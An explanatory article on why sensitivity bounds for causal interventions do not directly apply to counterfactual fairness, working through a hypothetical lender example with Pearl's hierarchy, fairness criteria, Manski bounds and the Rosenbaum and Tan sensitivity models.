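# Why sensitivity bounds for interventions do not carry over to counterfactual fairness

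## What is the difference between an interventional and a counterfactual question?

Sensitivity analysis is a set of causal inference methods for finding how much an unrecorded common cause could change an estimated effect. The analyst assumes a limit on the strength of that hidden cause, and a formula gives the lowest and highest effects that the limit and the data allow. These bounds are useful to auditors of automated decisions because a bank or a court rarely records everything that affects its decisions.

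A bound on what would happen if someone set an attribute such as race to one value for everyone does not, by itself, bound what would have happened to particular people had their own attribute been different. In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) argue that sensitivity models concern interventions while causal fairness concerns counterfactuals, so existing bounds are "not applicable" and fairness needs its own. Whether they are right depends on how the two kinds of question differ.

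### A lender and a model of it

Of every 1,000 applicants to a hypothetical lender, 200 belong to group 1 and 800 to group 0. The lender approves 100 of the 200 in group 1 (50%) and 480 of the 800 in group 0 (60%). The variable A is the applicant's group, and Y is the decision, with Y = 1 for an approval. The records contain only A and Y, not income or credit history, so they are not enough to explain why the approval rates differ by ten percentage points.

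*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as having four parts: background variables that come from outside the model, variables that the model explains, an equation for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness is in the background variables. Once they have values, the equations determine everything else, so the model represents each applicant as one setting of the background variables.

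Here is one model that fits the lender's records. Let U be the applicant's birthplace, 0 for a city and 1 for the countryside, with 55% of applicants city-born. Birthplace affects group: 3 in 11 of the city-born and 1 in 9 of the country-born belong to group 1, and a further background variable, which plays no part in the decision, settles who they are. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, give birthplace the same role in a model of criminal risk scores, on the ground that historical segregation can tie it to race. Let N stand for everything else about the application, on a scale from 0 to 1, with applicants spread evenly along it whatever their birthplace or group. The lender approves when

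N > 0.2 + 0.4·U + 0.2·A.

A country-born applicant thus faces a bar 0.4 higher than a city-born one, and membership of group 1 adds another 0.2. Per 1,000 applicants, the model gives these approvals:

| | City-born | Country-born | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 320 of 400 | 160 of 400 | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Group 1 | 90 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

### One question on each level

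The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often pictured as a ladder, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining.

At level one, association, an auditor may ask what share of group 1 the lender approves. This share, P(Y = 1 | A = 1), can be calculated directly from the records and is 50%.

A level-two question concerns an intervention, such as what share of all applicants the lender would approve if it treated everyone as group 0. This share is written P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)). The do-operator replaces the equation for A with the constant 0, leaves the other equations and the background distribution unchanged, and solves the model again. Y_a is the decision a given applicant would receive with A set to a, so P(Y_0 = 1) means the same as P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)). Every applicant has both a Y_0 and a Y_1, but the records show only one of them. In the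 model, setting A to 0 makes the bar 0.2 for the 550 city-born applicants and 0.6 for the 450 country-born, so the lender approves 440 and 180 of them, or 62% of all applicants.

Level three covers counterfactual questions, such as what share of the applicants in group 1 the lender would have approved had it treated them as group 0. This share is P(Y_0 = 1 | A = 1). The condition A = 1 refers to the applicants' actual group, while Y_0 is the decision the same people would have received if A had been set to 0. Group 1 has 150 city-born and 50 country-born members. With A set to 0, the lender would have approved 120 of the city-born and 20 of the country-born, or 70% of the group.

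The model therefore gives 50%, 62% and 70%. The 70% is higher than the 62% only because it covers group 1, where 75% of applicants are city-born, rather than all applicants, of whom 55% are. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treated its group-1 applicants needs the 70% figure.

Writers differ on where level two ends and level three begins. Pearl's convention classifies an expression by its form, so one that combines an intervention on A with the value of A that people actually had is level three. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, classify a question by the information needed to answer it. They put P(Y_0 = 1 | A = 1) on level two because it involves only one potential decision, and reserve level three for questions that need Y_0 and Y_1 jointly, such as what share of people would get different decisions in the two settings. They add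 that the label does not change what anyone can learn from data. Schröder and colleagues put all their fairness measures on level three, including one that contains an expression of the same form as P(Y_0 = 1 | A = 1), so their claim has to be judged by Pearl's convention.

### How a known model yields a counterfactual

If we know every equation and the background distribution, we can answer any counterfactual question in three steps. Suppose the auditor asks what fraction of the 100 refused group-1 applicants the lender would have approved if they had been members of group 0. In symbols, this fraction is P(Y_0 = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0).

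1. **Abduction** uses what happened to revise the distribution of the background variables. Of the 100 refused applicants, 60 are city-born, with N somewhere between 0 and 0.4, and 40 are country-born, with N somewhere between 0 and 0.8.
2. **Action** replaces the equation for A with the constant 0. The bar drops to 0.2 for the city-born and 0.6 for the country-born.
3. **Prediction** solves the altered equations with the revised background. Half of the 60 city-born applicants now clear the bar, and a quarter of the 40 country-born. That makes 30 and 10, so the lender would have approved 40 of the 100.

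An interventional calculation uses only action and prediction. It draws the background variables from the whole population, ignoring what happened to any individual. A counterfactual calculation adds abduction, which uses what actually happened to people to infer their background variables, and can be applied to a single person. For example, a city-born group-1 applicant with N = 0.3 was refused because of their group, whereas one with N = 0.1 would have been refused in either group.

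According to Wu and Wang, this procedure requires a known model and evidence from which the background variables can be inferred. A lender's records usually meet neither condition, and an experiment does not always help. Bareinboim and colleagues consider patients who died without taking a drug and ask what share would have lived had they taken it. Their fully specified model gives about 2%, but no experiment could sample that quantity, because nobody can bring the patients back and treat them. The refused applicants pose a similar problem because the lender has already decided their cases under the other setting.

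Questions that condition on the group alone are easier to answer. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim (2025) report that an experimenter can in principle sample a quantity of the form P(Y_0 = 1 | A = 1) by "counterfactual randomization", which assigns a value at random while recording the value each person would naturally have had. A lender could do something close to this by recording every applicant's group and then showing its loan officers a randomly chosen group label.

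### Confounding

Birthplace is a common cause of group and decision in the model, so the observed approval rates understate the effect of group. The lender approves 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a difference of 10 points. If we set the group for everyone, the lender approves 62% under A = 0 and 42% under A = 1, a difference of 20 points. The observed difference is smaller because group 1 contains more city-born applicants, whom the lender favours, and this offsets half of the penalty for being in group 1.

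An auditor who knew each applicant's birthplace could correct the distortion. Approval rates for group 0 are 80% among the city-born and 40% among the country-born, and weighting these by the shares of applicants in each category, 55% and 45%, recovers the 62%. If birthplace is not recorded, U is an unmeasured confounder and the auditor cannot make this correction.

Confounding can also reverse a comparison. In the drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't take it. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to the disease, and resistant people are more likely to have the symptom for which doctors prescribe the drug. Most of the people who take the drug therefore survive even though it is harmful.

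### What the data fix and what they leave open

The auditor does not have the model, and the lender's three figures (20%, 50% and 60%) fit many other models. In one, group and decision have no common cause, and the whole gap is an effect of group. In another, the lender ignores group and approves 80% of city-born and 30% of country-born applicants, while 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 were born in the country.

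| Model | Approval rate of group 1 | Rate if everyone were group 0 | Rate for actual group 1, had they been group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace hides half the penalty | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| No common cause | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Lender ignores group | 50% | 58% | 50% |

A quantity is identified when it takes the same value in every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. The approval rate of group 1 is identified, but the quantities in the other two columns are not. If we also assume there is no common cause, only the middle row remains, and both causal quantities are identified at 60%. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level almost never determine the levels above it without further assumptions.

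When a quantity is not identified, the auditor can still look for the range of values consistent with the data and assumptions. This is called partial identification. The best-known example is the set of bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which assume nothing about confounding. They apply to the earlier question of what share of applicants the lender would approve if it treated everyone as group 0. The 800 applicants in group 0 already receive that treatment, and 480 of them get a loan. If the lender treated the 200 applicants in group 1 the same way, it might approve none of them or all of them. The share therefore lies between 48% (480 of 1,000) and 68% (680 of 1,000).

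*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) gives a formula for Manski's bounds. For the difference that group makes, P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1), the formula gives an interval from −58 to +42 percentage points. The interval is 100 points wide whatever the data, so it always includes zero. Narrowing it requires further assumptions, such as a limit on the strength of unmeasured confounding.

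The same records do not limit the answer to the level-three question about group 1. If those 200 people had been members of group 0, the lender might have approved none of them or all of them, so the possible approval rate ranges from 0% to 100%.

A valid bound always contains the true value when the assumptions hold. A sharp bound is also as narrow as the data and assumptions permit. For the share approved if everyone were group 0, an interval from 40% to 75% would be valid but wider than necessary. The interval from 48% to 68% is sharp because some model that fits the records reaches each end of it. A sharp bound can still miss the true value if an assumption is false, and Maringgele notes that provably sharp bounds can miss it in simulations.

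### What it means to set a group

Some authors doubt that "setting" A means anything when A is race or sex. One tradition in statistics holds that a cause must be something a person could manipulate, and nobody can assign an individual's race. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) traces this tradition to Paul Holland, among others. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) contrasts it with Pearl's school, which requires only a hypothetical intervention in a stated model. The moon's gravity, for example, causes the tides even though nobody can switch it off.

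Another answer is to intervene on the decision-maker instead of the applicant, and ask how the same official would have responded to a person or a file of another race. Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), interpret experiments that randomise the names on job applications this way, as interventions on perceived race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects that a racial category consists partly of the traits that go with it, such as neighbourhood, so a comparison that holds those traits fixed no longer compares races. Leavitt replies that deciding whether to hold them fixed means choosing between several well-defined effects. The choice can change the finding, as in Leavitt's reanalysis of a campaign experiment, where Hispanic voters preferred a candidate of their own ethnicity when the associated traits varied along with ethnicity, but showed no such preference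 when the traits stayed the same.

In the lending example, A is the applicant's group as the lender records or perceives it. Setting A changes that record or perception but leaves the applicant's birthplace and the rest of their background unchanged. If a published model treats race or sex as a variable with its own causes and effects, the model's equations define what it means to set that variable. Anyone who disputes the equations therefore has reason to dispute the resulting number.

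## Which fairness criteria are counterfactual?

Causal fairness criteria compare the decisions people would receive under different values of a protected attribute. Whether a criterion is interventional or counterfactual depends on which people it covers and what else may change along with the attribute.

### The Standard Fairness Model

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, divide the variables around a decision into four groups. A is the protected attribute and Y the outcome. The covariates Z may be associated with A, but A does not affect them. The mediators M are variables that A may affect and that may in turn affect the outcome. The diagram that connects the four is the Standard Fairness Model:

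```
    ┌──────── Z ────────┐
    │         │         │
    ▼         ▼         ▼
    A ──────► M ──────► Y
    │                   ▲
    └───────────────────┘
```

An arrow means only that one variable may affect another, so the assumptions are in the missing arrows. A has no arrow to Z, and no unrecorded variable affects more than one of the groups. Z and M can each contain many variables, and the analyst need not know how the variables inside a group affect each other.

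In the lending example, birthplace (U in the earlier equations) becomes the covariate Z if the lender records it. For a mediator, suppose that loan officers chase up missing documents less often when they take an applicant to be in group 1. Let M = 1 if the file is still incomplete when the lender decides. With A set to 0, 20% of applicants would have an incomplete file. With A set to 1, those same people and another 40% would, whatever their birthplace. The lender now approves when

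N > 0.15 + 0.4·Z + 0.1·A + 0.25·M.

Incomplete files raise the average bar by 0.05 under A = 0 and by 0.15 under A = 1. Of the old 0.2 penalty for group 1, 0.1 therefore acts through the file and 0.1 acts directly. All the approval rates in the previous section stay the same.

### Criteria that average over everyone or over one group

The simplest criterion uses the total effect, P(y_1) − P(y_0), where y_a means approval with A set to a. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call a decision rule "fair on average causal effect" (FACE) if this difference is zero. The lender's rule fails because the difference is 42% − 62%, or −20 percentage points. FACE is interventional because each rate describes the whole population under a single setting of A.

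The second criterion, "fair on average causal effect on the treated" (FACT), covers only the people in one group. For group 1, it requires P(y_1 | A = 1) − P(y_0 | A = 1) to be zero. The second term makes FACT counterfactual by Pearl's convention. For the lender, the two rates are 50% and 70%, a difference of −20 points. This matches the total effect because the example penalises everyone equally on average, but the two effects can differ. If the lender added 0.2 to the bar only for city-born members of group 1, the total effect would be −11 points and the effect on group 1 would be −15, since 55% of all applicants and 75% of group 1 are city-born.

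Khademi and colleagues found an apparent disagreement of this kind in New York police records from 2014. Averaged over everyone, the odds of arrest after a stop were 1.31 times as high for Black-Hispanic men as for white men, a statistically significant difference. When they estimated FACT by matching similar men, none of four matching methods gave a significant result. They suggest that the two criteria differ because they cover different people, but the two effects could easily be equal, since the four FACT estimates correspond to odds ratios between 1.05 and 1.38, with wide margins of error. The researchers also adjusted for dozens of recorded features and note that their estimates are therefore probably direct rather than total effects.

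They then tested their FACT results against hidden confounding by raising a sensitivity parameter Γ until the significance of the results changed. They were therefore applying a standard sensitivity method to a level-three quantity four years before Schröder and colleagues wrote that such methods do not apply to causal fairness.

The rate P(y_0 | A = 1) also appears in a measure that compares different people under the same setting. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, define the counterfactual spurious effect as

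SE_{0,1}(y) = P(y_0 | A = 1) − P(y | A = 0).

The lender would approve 70% of group 1 if it treated them as group 0, and it approves 60% of group 0. The spurious effect is therefore +10 points, and it arises only because more of group 1 was born in the city. "Spurious" here means that the difference does not come from any effect of A.

### Direct and indirect effects

Zhang and Bareinboim use nested counterfactuals to separate the direct penalty from the one that acts through the file. The rate P(y_{1, m_0} | A = 0) is the share of group 0 that the lender would approve if it decided on them as members of group 1, but with each file as it would have been for a member of group 0. No single setting of A produces this combination. The lender could create it only by showing the label for group 0 to the officer who collects the documents and the label for group 1 to the officer who decides.

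The counterfactual direct and indirect effects are

DE_{0,1}(y | a) = P(y_{1, m_0} | A = a) − P(y_0 | A = a),

IE_{0,1}(y | a) = P(y_{0, m_1} | A = a) − P(y_0 | A = a).

The direct effect comes from changing the group while holding the mediator fixed, and the indirect effect comes from doing the opposite. For the 800 applicants in group 0, the direct change raises every bar by 0.1 and lowers the approval rate from 60% to 50%. Changing the files but not the group the lender sees when deciding would raise the average bar by 0.1 and also lower the approval rate to 50%.

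Counterfactual quantities like these are sometimes computable from ordinary records. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that if the Standard Fairness Model holds and the records include Z and M, the direct effect equals

Σ_{z,m} [P(y | A = 1, m, z) − P(y | A = 0, m, z)] · P(m | A = 0, z) · P(z | A = a).

The formula compares the two groups within each combination of birthplace and file completeness, then averages over the combinations. Among city-born applicants with incomplete files, for example, the lender approves 50% of group 1 and 60% of group 0. Group 1's approval rate is also 10 points lower in the other three combinations, so the direct effect is −10 points. If the records omit birthplace, the formula no longer applies and the auditor needs bounds.

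### Splitting the observed gap

Group 1's approval rate is 10 points below group 0's. To see how the effects add up to this gap, start with group 0 and change one thing at a time:

| Whose approval rate | Rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, as observed | 60% | |
| Group 0, decided on as group 1, files unchanged | 50% | −10 (direct) |
| Group 0, treated as group 1 throughout | 40% | −10 (indirect) |
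| Group 1, as observed | 50% | +10 (spurious) |

Zhang and Bareinboim call the general version the causal explanation formula. With TV (total variation) for the observed gap P(y | A = 1) − P(y | A = 0), it reads

TV_{0,1}(y) = DE_{0,1}(y | 0) − SE_{1,0}(y) − IE_{1,0}(y | 0).

The last two effects have minus signs because they are measured in the reverse direction, from group 1 to group 0. In the example, IE_{1,0}(y | 0) is 50% − 40%, or +10 points, and SE_{1,0}(y) is 40% − 50%, or −10 points. The sum is −10 + 10 − 10 = −10 points, which matches TV_{0,1}(y). An equivalent version starts from group 1 and reverses the direct effect instead: TV_{0,1}(y) = SE_{0,1}(y) + IE_{0,1}(y | 1) − DE_{1,0}(y | 1).

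Later papers vary the presentation. Schröder and colleagues put the indirect term before the spurious one. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) does the same and also uses expected values in place of probabilities. Both papers keep the original signs. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version with three plus signs and all effects measured in the same direction, but it holds only for linear models.

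The plain sum can be badly wrong when the attribute and the mediator interact. Suppose a lender raises the bar by 0.25 for members of group 1 with incomplete files, and otherwise ignores group. The total effect is then −15 points, because 60% of people would have an incomplete file as members of group 1. Measured in the same direction, the direct effect is −5 points and the indirect effect is zero, since the lender ignores incomplete files from group 0. The plain sum therefore misses 10 of the 15 points. The indirect effect in the reverse direction is +10, and subtracting it from −5 gives the correct −15.

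### Kusner's counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner and colleagues move from groups to individuals, whom they describe by their recorded features X. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features, every group a and every alternative a',

P(y_a | X = x, A = a) = P(y_a' | X = x, A = a).

Here X consists of birthplace and the state of the file. The condition X = x describes people's actual features. Changing A from a to a' may also change anything A affects, including features in X.

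The lender approves 45 of the 90 city-born members of group 1 whose files are incomplete, or 50%. If it had treated them as group 0, its officers would have completed 60 of the 90 files, and it would have approved 51 of those 60 applicants and 18 of the remaining 30, or 77% of the 90. This calculation follows Kusner and colleagues, who hold constant only what does not causally depend on A. Some later descriptions of the criterion, such as those in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) and by Rho and colleagues, hold all other attributes constant. The 90 files would then stay incomplete, and the lender would approve 54 applicants, or 60%. The gap between 50% and 60% is only the direct penalty.

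A rule can therefore ignore the protected attribute and still fail. If the lender dropped A from its equation, group membership would still affect decisions through the files. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively, they pay more without being riskier to insure. Even a perfect forecast of loan default can fail, for instance if prejudiced employers keep members of one group out of work and so make them more likely to default. The surest way to pass is to use only variables that A does not affect.

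### The flip rate

The flip rate, P(Y_0 ≠ Y_1), is the share of people whose decision would differ if their group differed. For the lender it is 20%. Moving from group 0 to group 1 never lowers anyone's approval threshold, so no one gains approval, and the 20-point fall in approvals equals the share of people who would lose it. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that observational data can never supply the joint distribution of Y_0 and Y_1. The flip rate depends on that distribution, so it is on level three even for Wu and Wang, who put FACT on level two.

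Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee a flip rate of zero. Suppose a lender approves group-0 applicants with N above 0.5 and group-1 applicants with N below 0.5, where N is absent from the records. Whatever the applicant's recorded features, the probability of approval is 50% in either group, so the rule satisfies the equation. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Kusner and colleagues write that the attribute should not be a cause of the decision in any individual instance, which is a stronger condition than their equation. If the auditor obtained N and added it to X, the lender's rule would violate the equation.

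### Why the criteria disagree

Two more lenders show how widely the verdicts can differ. At the second lender, birthplace is unrelated to group and the decision rule is the same as the first lender's, but officers take more care with group 1's paperwork. With A set to 0, 60% of applicants would have an incomplete file, and only a third of those would also have one with A set to 1. The third lender, from the previous section, ignores group and favours city-born applicants, who are more common in group 0. Figures are in percentage points except for the flip rate, and the direct, indirect and spurious parts add up to the observed gap.

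| Measure | First lender | Second lender | Third lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Total effect (FACE) | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on group 1 (FACT) | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct part | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Indirect part | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Spurious part | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Flip rate | 20% | 12% | 0% |

The second lender passes both of Khademi and colleagues' criteria because its direct penalty and its help with paperwork cancel out on average. For the 40% of applicants whose files would be incomplete only in group 0, moving to group 1 lowers the approval threshold by 0.15, and for the other 60% it raises the threshold by 0.1. With a change of group, 6% of all applicants would therefore gain approval and another 6% would lose it. In a simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the direct and indirect effects were each about −0.8,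 but the observed gap was only 0.009 and the total effect was −0.006. These effects can cancel despite having the same sign because the explanation formula subtracts the indirect one.

At the third lender, the whole gap comes from a common cause, and the lender satisfies every criterion based on the effects of A. Zhang and Bareinboim describe a similar case, in which an employer hires only well-educated applicants in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers get fewer jobs, but religion has no effect on hiring. The spurious effect is the only causal measure in their comparison that reflects the disparity.

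For cases like this, Kusner and colleagues argue that if it seems wrong to let a cause of the protected attribute influence decisions, that cause should be protected too. If the list of protected attributes includes race, for example, it should also include the mother's race. Extending the list this way brings counterfactual fairness much closer to demographic parity, the requirement that approval rates be equal across groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness always implies demographic parity. The third lender is a counterexample, but the implication holds if A shares no causes with anything else in the model. Both groups would then have the same approval rate under A = 0, and counterfactual fairness makes each group's observed rate equal to that rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic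 Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence in its title.

That condition is demanding because, as Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) observe in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, it requires the protected attribute to behave like a treatment in a randomised trial. Even for sex, which is close to random at birth, the condition can fail in the data an auditor sees, because people's own choices affect whether they appear in those data. A man who applied to law school might never have applied had he been born a woman. Fawkes and colleagues also imagine an applicant who reached the same stage as others despite a disability that halves the hours they can work. This applicant is probably exceptional, but a model that assumes random assignment would predict that, without the disability, they would be only an average applicant.

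### Legal categories and moral choices

Zhang and Bareinboim relate the three effects to two doctrines that courts in the United States and the European Union apply. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute A itself in a decision. A nonzero direct effect is evidence of disparate treatment, because the effect is always zero when the decision rule does not use A. A zero effect is weaker evidence that the rule does not use A, since penalties for some people can cancel favours to others. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral has worse results for one group, as when a bank refuses loans to whole districts whose residents are mostly of one race. Schröder and colleagues likewise interpret the direct effect as direct discrimination and the other two together as indirect discrimination.

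Disparate impact law allows some differences on grounds of business necessity, so an analyst has to decide which causal paths are acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. Two models fit the admission rates by gender equally well. In the first, women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants, and the university ignores gender. In the second, the university favours men, and the choice of department makes no difference. A causal analysis can distinguish the two, but whether the gap is acceptable under the first model depends on what one thinks of the pressures behind women's choices.

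*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns such judgments into a criterion that requires zero effect along every path outside a chosen business-necessity set. Okanović and colleagues let the analyst name the variables that may carry an effect. In their example, the analyst permits education, so sex may affect salary through education, or through education and then employment, but not through employment alone. Kusner's criterion allows no such exceptions because it counts every effect of the attribute as unfair.

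Data cannot determine which variables belong on the list of permitted variables. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the counterfactual worlds to compare with the actual one must also be chosen before any calculation. The first lender could argue that every bank turns down incomplete applications, but its applicants could reply that the lender's own officers left the files incomplete. An auditor who sides with the lender will report a penalty of 10 points for belonging to group 1, while one who sides with the applicants will report 20.

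## What does a standard sensitivity bound guarantee?

Both auditors need the applicants' birthplaces to calculate their figures. Without this data, they can only establish that the total effect is between −58 and +42 percentage points, unless they adopt a sensitivity model to narrow the range.

### From smoking to matched pairs

In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. A year later, Cornfield and colleagues replied with the first formal sensitivity analysis of an observational study, which Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) describe in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*. They calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole association. That seemed unlikely,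 so the calculation strengthened the case that smoking causes lung cancer. Other associations were later contradicted. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that beta carotene in the diet lowers the risk of lung cancer, but four years later a large randomised trial found 18% more cases among men who received it.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Certain Permutation Inferences in Matched Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum, 1987) developed a general method for studies that match treated people with untreated people who have the same recorded features. *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs* (Li, 2024) describes the idea as biased randomisation within each matched set. Rosenbaum's model assumes that if two people have the same recorded features, the odds of treatment for one are at most Γ times the odds for the other. In a pair with one treated member,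 each person's chance of being the one treated is therefore between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ).

The lender's records contain no features to match on, so an auditor can pair the 200 applicants in group 1 with 200 from group 0 at random. On average, 60 pairs will combine an approved member of group 0 with a refused member of group 1, and 40 will show the reverse. The auditor then tests the hypothesis that group made no difference to anyone's decision, which means that the flip rate is zero. If this is true and there is no confounding, these 100 pairs behave like tosses of a fair coin, and 60 or more would go against group 1 about 3% of the time. At Γ = 1.2, the probability that each pair goes against group 1 could be up to 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%, and the same result could occur 16% of the time, so the evidence of any effect is weak. With many more applicants and the same 60% share, chance would hardly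 matter, and the auditor could reject the hypothesis for any Γ below 1.5, the value at which that probability can reach 60%.

Course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison translate Γ into the strength of a hidden cause of both treatment and outcome. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer holds up at Γ = 5, which corresponds to a gene that multiplies both the odds of smoking and the odds of cancer by Γ + √(Γ² − 1), or 9.9. For the lender, Γ = 1.5 corresponds to a hidden cause that multiplies both odds by 2.6.

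### Tan's odds-ratio condition

Tan (2006), in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*, compares each person with the average instead of with another person. This is the marginal sensitivity model. In its usual form, with U as the unmeasured confounder, it requires for every value u that

1/Γ ≤ [P(A = 1 | U = u) / P(A = 0 | U = u)] ÷ [P(A = 1) / P(A = 0)] ≤ Γ.

If the records include covariates, every probability is also conditional on them. Learning U can multiply or divide the odds that a person belongs to group 1 by at most Γ. Γ therefore limits how strongly the unmeasured cause is linked to the attribute, but not how much that cause affects the decision.

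In the birthplace model, the overall odds of belonging to group 1 are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Among city-born applicants they are 150 to 400, which is 1.5 times as high, and among country-born applicants they are 50 to 400, which is half as high. Tan's condition therefore holds for birthplace only if Γ is at least 2. Rosenbaum's model compares city-born and country-born applicants directly, so it needs a Γ of 3. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for models that fit the data, Rosenbaum's condition at some Γ implies Tan's at the same Γ, but Tan's condition must hold at √Γ to imply Rosenbaum's at Γ.

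Tan's original version replaces U with the decision a person would receive, Y_0 or Y_1. By Bayes's rule, the condition on Y_0 then becomes

1/Γ ≤ P(Y_0 = y | A = 1) / P(Y_0 = y | A = 0) ≤ Γ,

with a matching condition on Y_1. The denominator comes from the records, and the numerator describes decisions that nobody saw. In the birthplace model, the lender would refuse 30% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 if it treated everyone as group 0. The ratio is 0.75, so this version needs a Γ of 1.33. The value is lower than 2 because birthplace only partly determines who gets a loan.

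### The bounds at Γ = 1.2

Suppose the auditor assumes that Γ is 1.2. The first unknown is the share of group 1 that the lender would have approved had they been in group 0. The lender approved 60% of group 0 and refused 40%. Under Tan's condition, the auditor can get the possible shares for group 1 by multiplying each of these shares by any factor between 1/1.2 and 1.2, provided the results total 100%.

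The auditor finds the highest possible approval rate by reducing refusals as far as the limit allows, from 40% to 33.3%. Approvals rise to 66.7%, which is 1.11 times the original 60% and so within the limit. The auditor finds the lowest rate by raising refusals from 40% to 48%, which leaves 52% for approvals. The same steps, starting from group 1's record, give the range for group 0 under the opposite setting. Averaging the known and unknown rates, weighted by group size, gives the range for all applicants.

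| Setting | Known approval rate | Range for the other group | Range for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated as group 0 | 60% (group 0) | 52% to 66.7% | 58.4% to 61.3% |
| Everyone treated as group 1 | 50% (group 1) | 41.7% to 58.3% | 43.3% to 56.7% |

The second range for all applicants is much wider because 800 of the 1,000 decisions are unknown, compared with 200 in the first row. The smallest penalty for group 1 is 58.4% − 56.7%, or 1.7 points, and the largest is 61.3% − 43.3%, or 18.0 points. If Γ = 1.2 is a correct limit, the total effect P(y_1) − P(y_0) is between −18.0 and −1.7 points, and the lender penalises group 1.

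In the birthplace model, however, the penalty is 20 points. This lies outside the interval because the model needs a Γ of at least 1.33, which violates the assumption. At Γ = 2 the total effect could be anywhere from −34 to +16 points. This interval contains the true value but no longer shows whether the lender penalises group 1. As Γ grows without limit, the bounds widen to Manski's.

These bounds are also calculated as if the lender's approval rates were exact. With 1,000 applicants, the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone could produce a lower bound of 1.7 points. Tan did not allow for sampling error, but Zhao and colleagues do, by drawing many random samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the bounds each time. Their confidence interval runs from a low percentile of the lower bounds to a high percentile of the upper bounds. For this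 lender, the interval would include zero even at Γ = 1.2.

### The breakdown value

The smallest penalty that the data allow reaches zero at Γ = 1.25, which is therefore the breakdown value for the sign of the effect. At that value, if the lender treated all applicants as group 0, it might approve as few as 50% of group 1, which would make the overall approval rate 58%. If it treated all applicants as group 1, it might approve as many as 60% of group 0, and the overall rate would also be 58%.

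The bound is reached in a model where the lender ignores group and approves exactly the 580 applicants who have some unrecorded trait. Of these, 100 belong to group 1, as do 100 of the 420 applicants without the trait. The lender then approves 50% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, matching the records. The odds of belonging to group 1 are 100 to 480 with the trait and 100 to 320 without it, or 0.83 and 1.25 times the overall odds. The second figure is 1.5 times the first, which is why the evidence from matched pairs holds up to 1.5 on Rosenbaum's scale.

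A cause that affects the decision less must have a stronger link to group to produce the same gap. At the third lender from the previous section, birthplace explains the whole gap but does not by itself determine any applicant's decision, and its link to group has strength 1.5. The breakdown value of 1.25 is the lowest strength at which any hidden cause could explain the gap, and most causes would need a stronger link.

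Tan illustrates the method with invented data on alcohol and headaches. After adjustment for income, the headache rate is 70.0% among drinkers and 58.3% among non-drinkers. At Γ = 1.5, the rate if everyone drank could be as low as 64.5%, and the rate if nobody drank could be as high as 66.9%. An unmeasured characteristic of that strength could therefore account for the whole difference.

### What the sharpness results prove

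If a sensitivity analysis gives bounds that include zero at a small Γ, the finding may be fragile, or the bounds may be wider than the assumption requires. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) shows that the method of Zhao and colleagues gives bounds that are too wide in almost every application with covariates. The method allows every set of treatment probabilities within the limit set by Γ, including some that contradict the data.

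In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, half of the people at each value of a covariate receive a treatment. The older method allows a hidden cause to make the probability of treatment 1/3 for everyone with a low value and 2/3 for everyone with a high value. If those were the true probabilities, two thirds of the people with high values would have received the treatment, but only half did. At Γ = 2, the sharp bounds on the average outcome under treatment are ±0.27, while the older bounds become arbitrarily wide as the covariate varies more.

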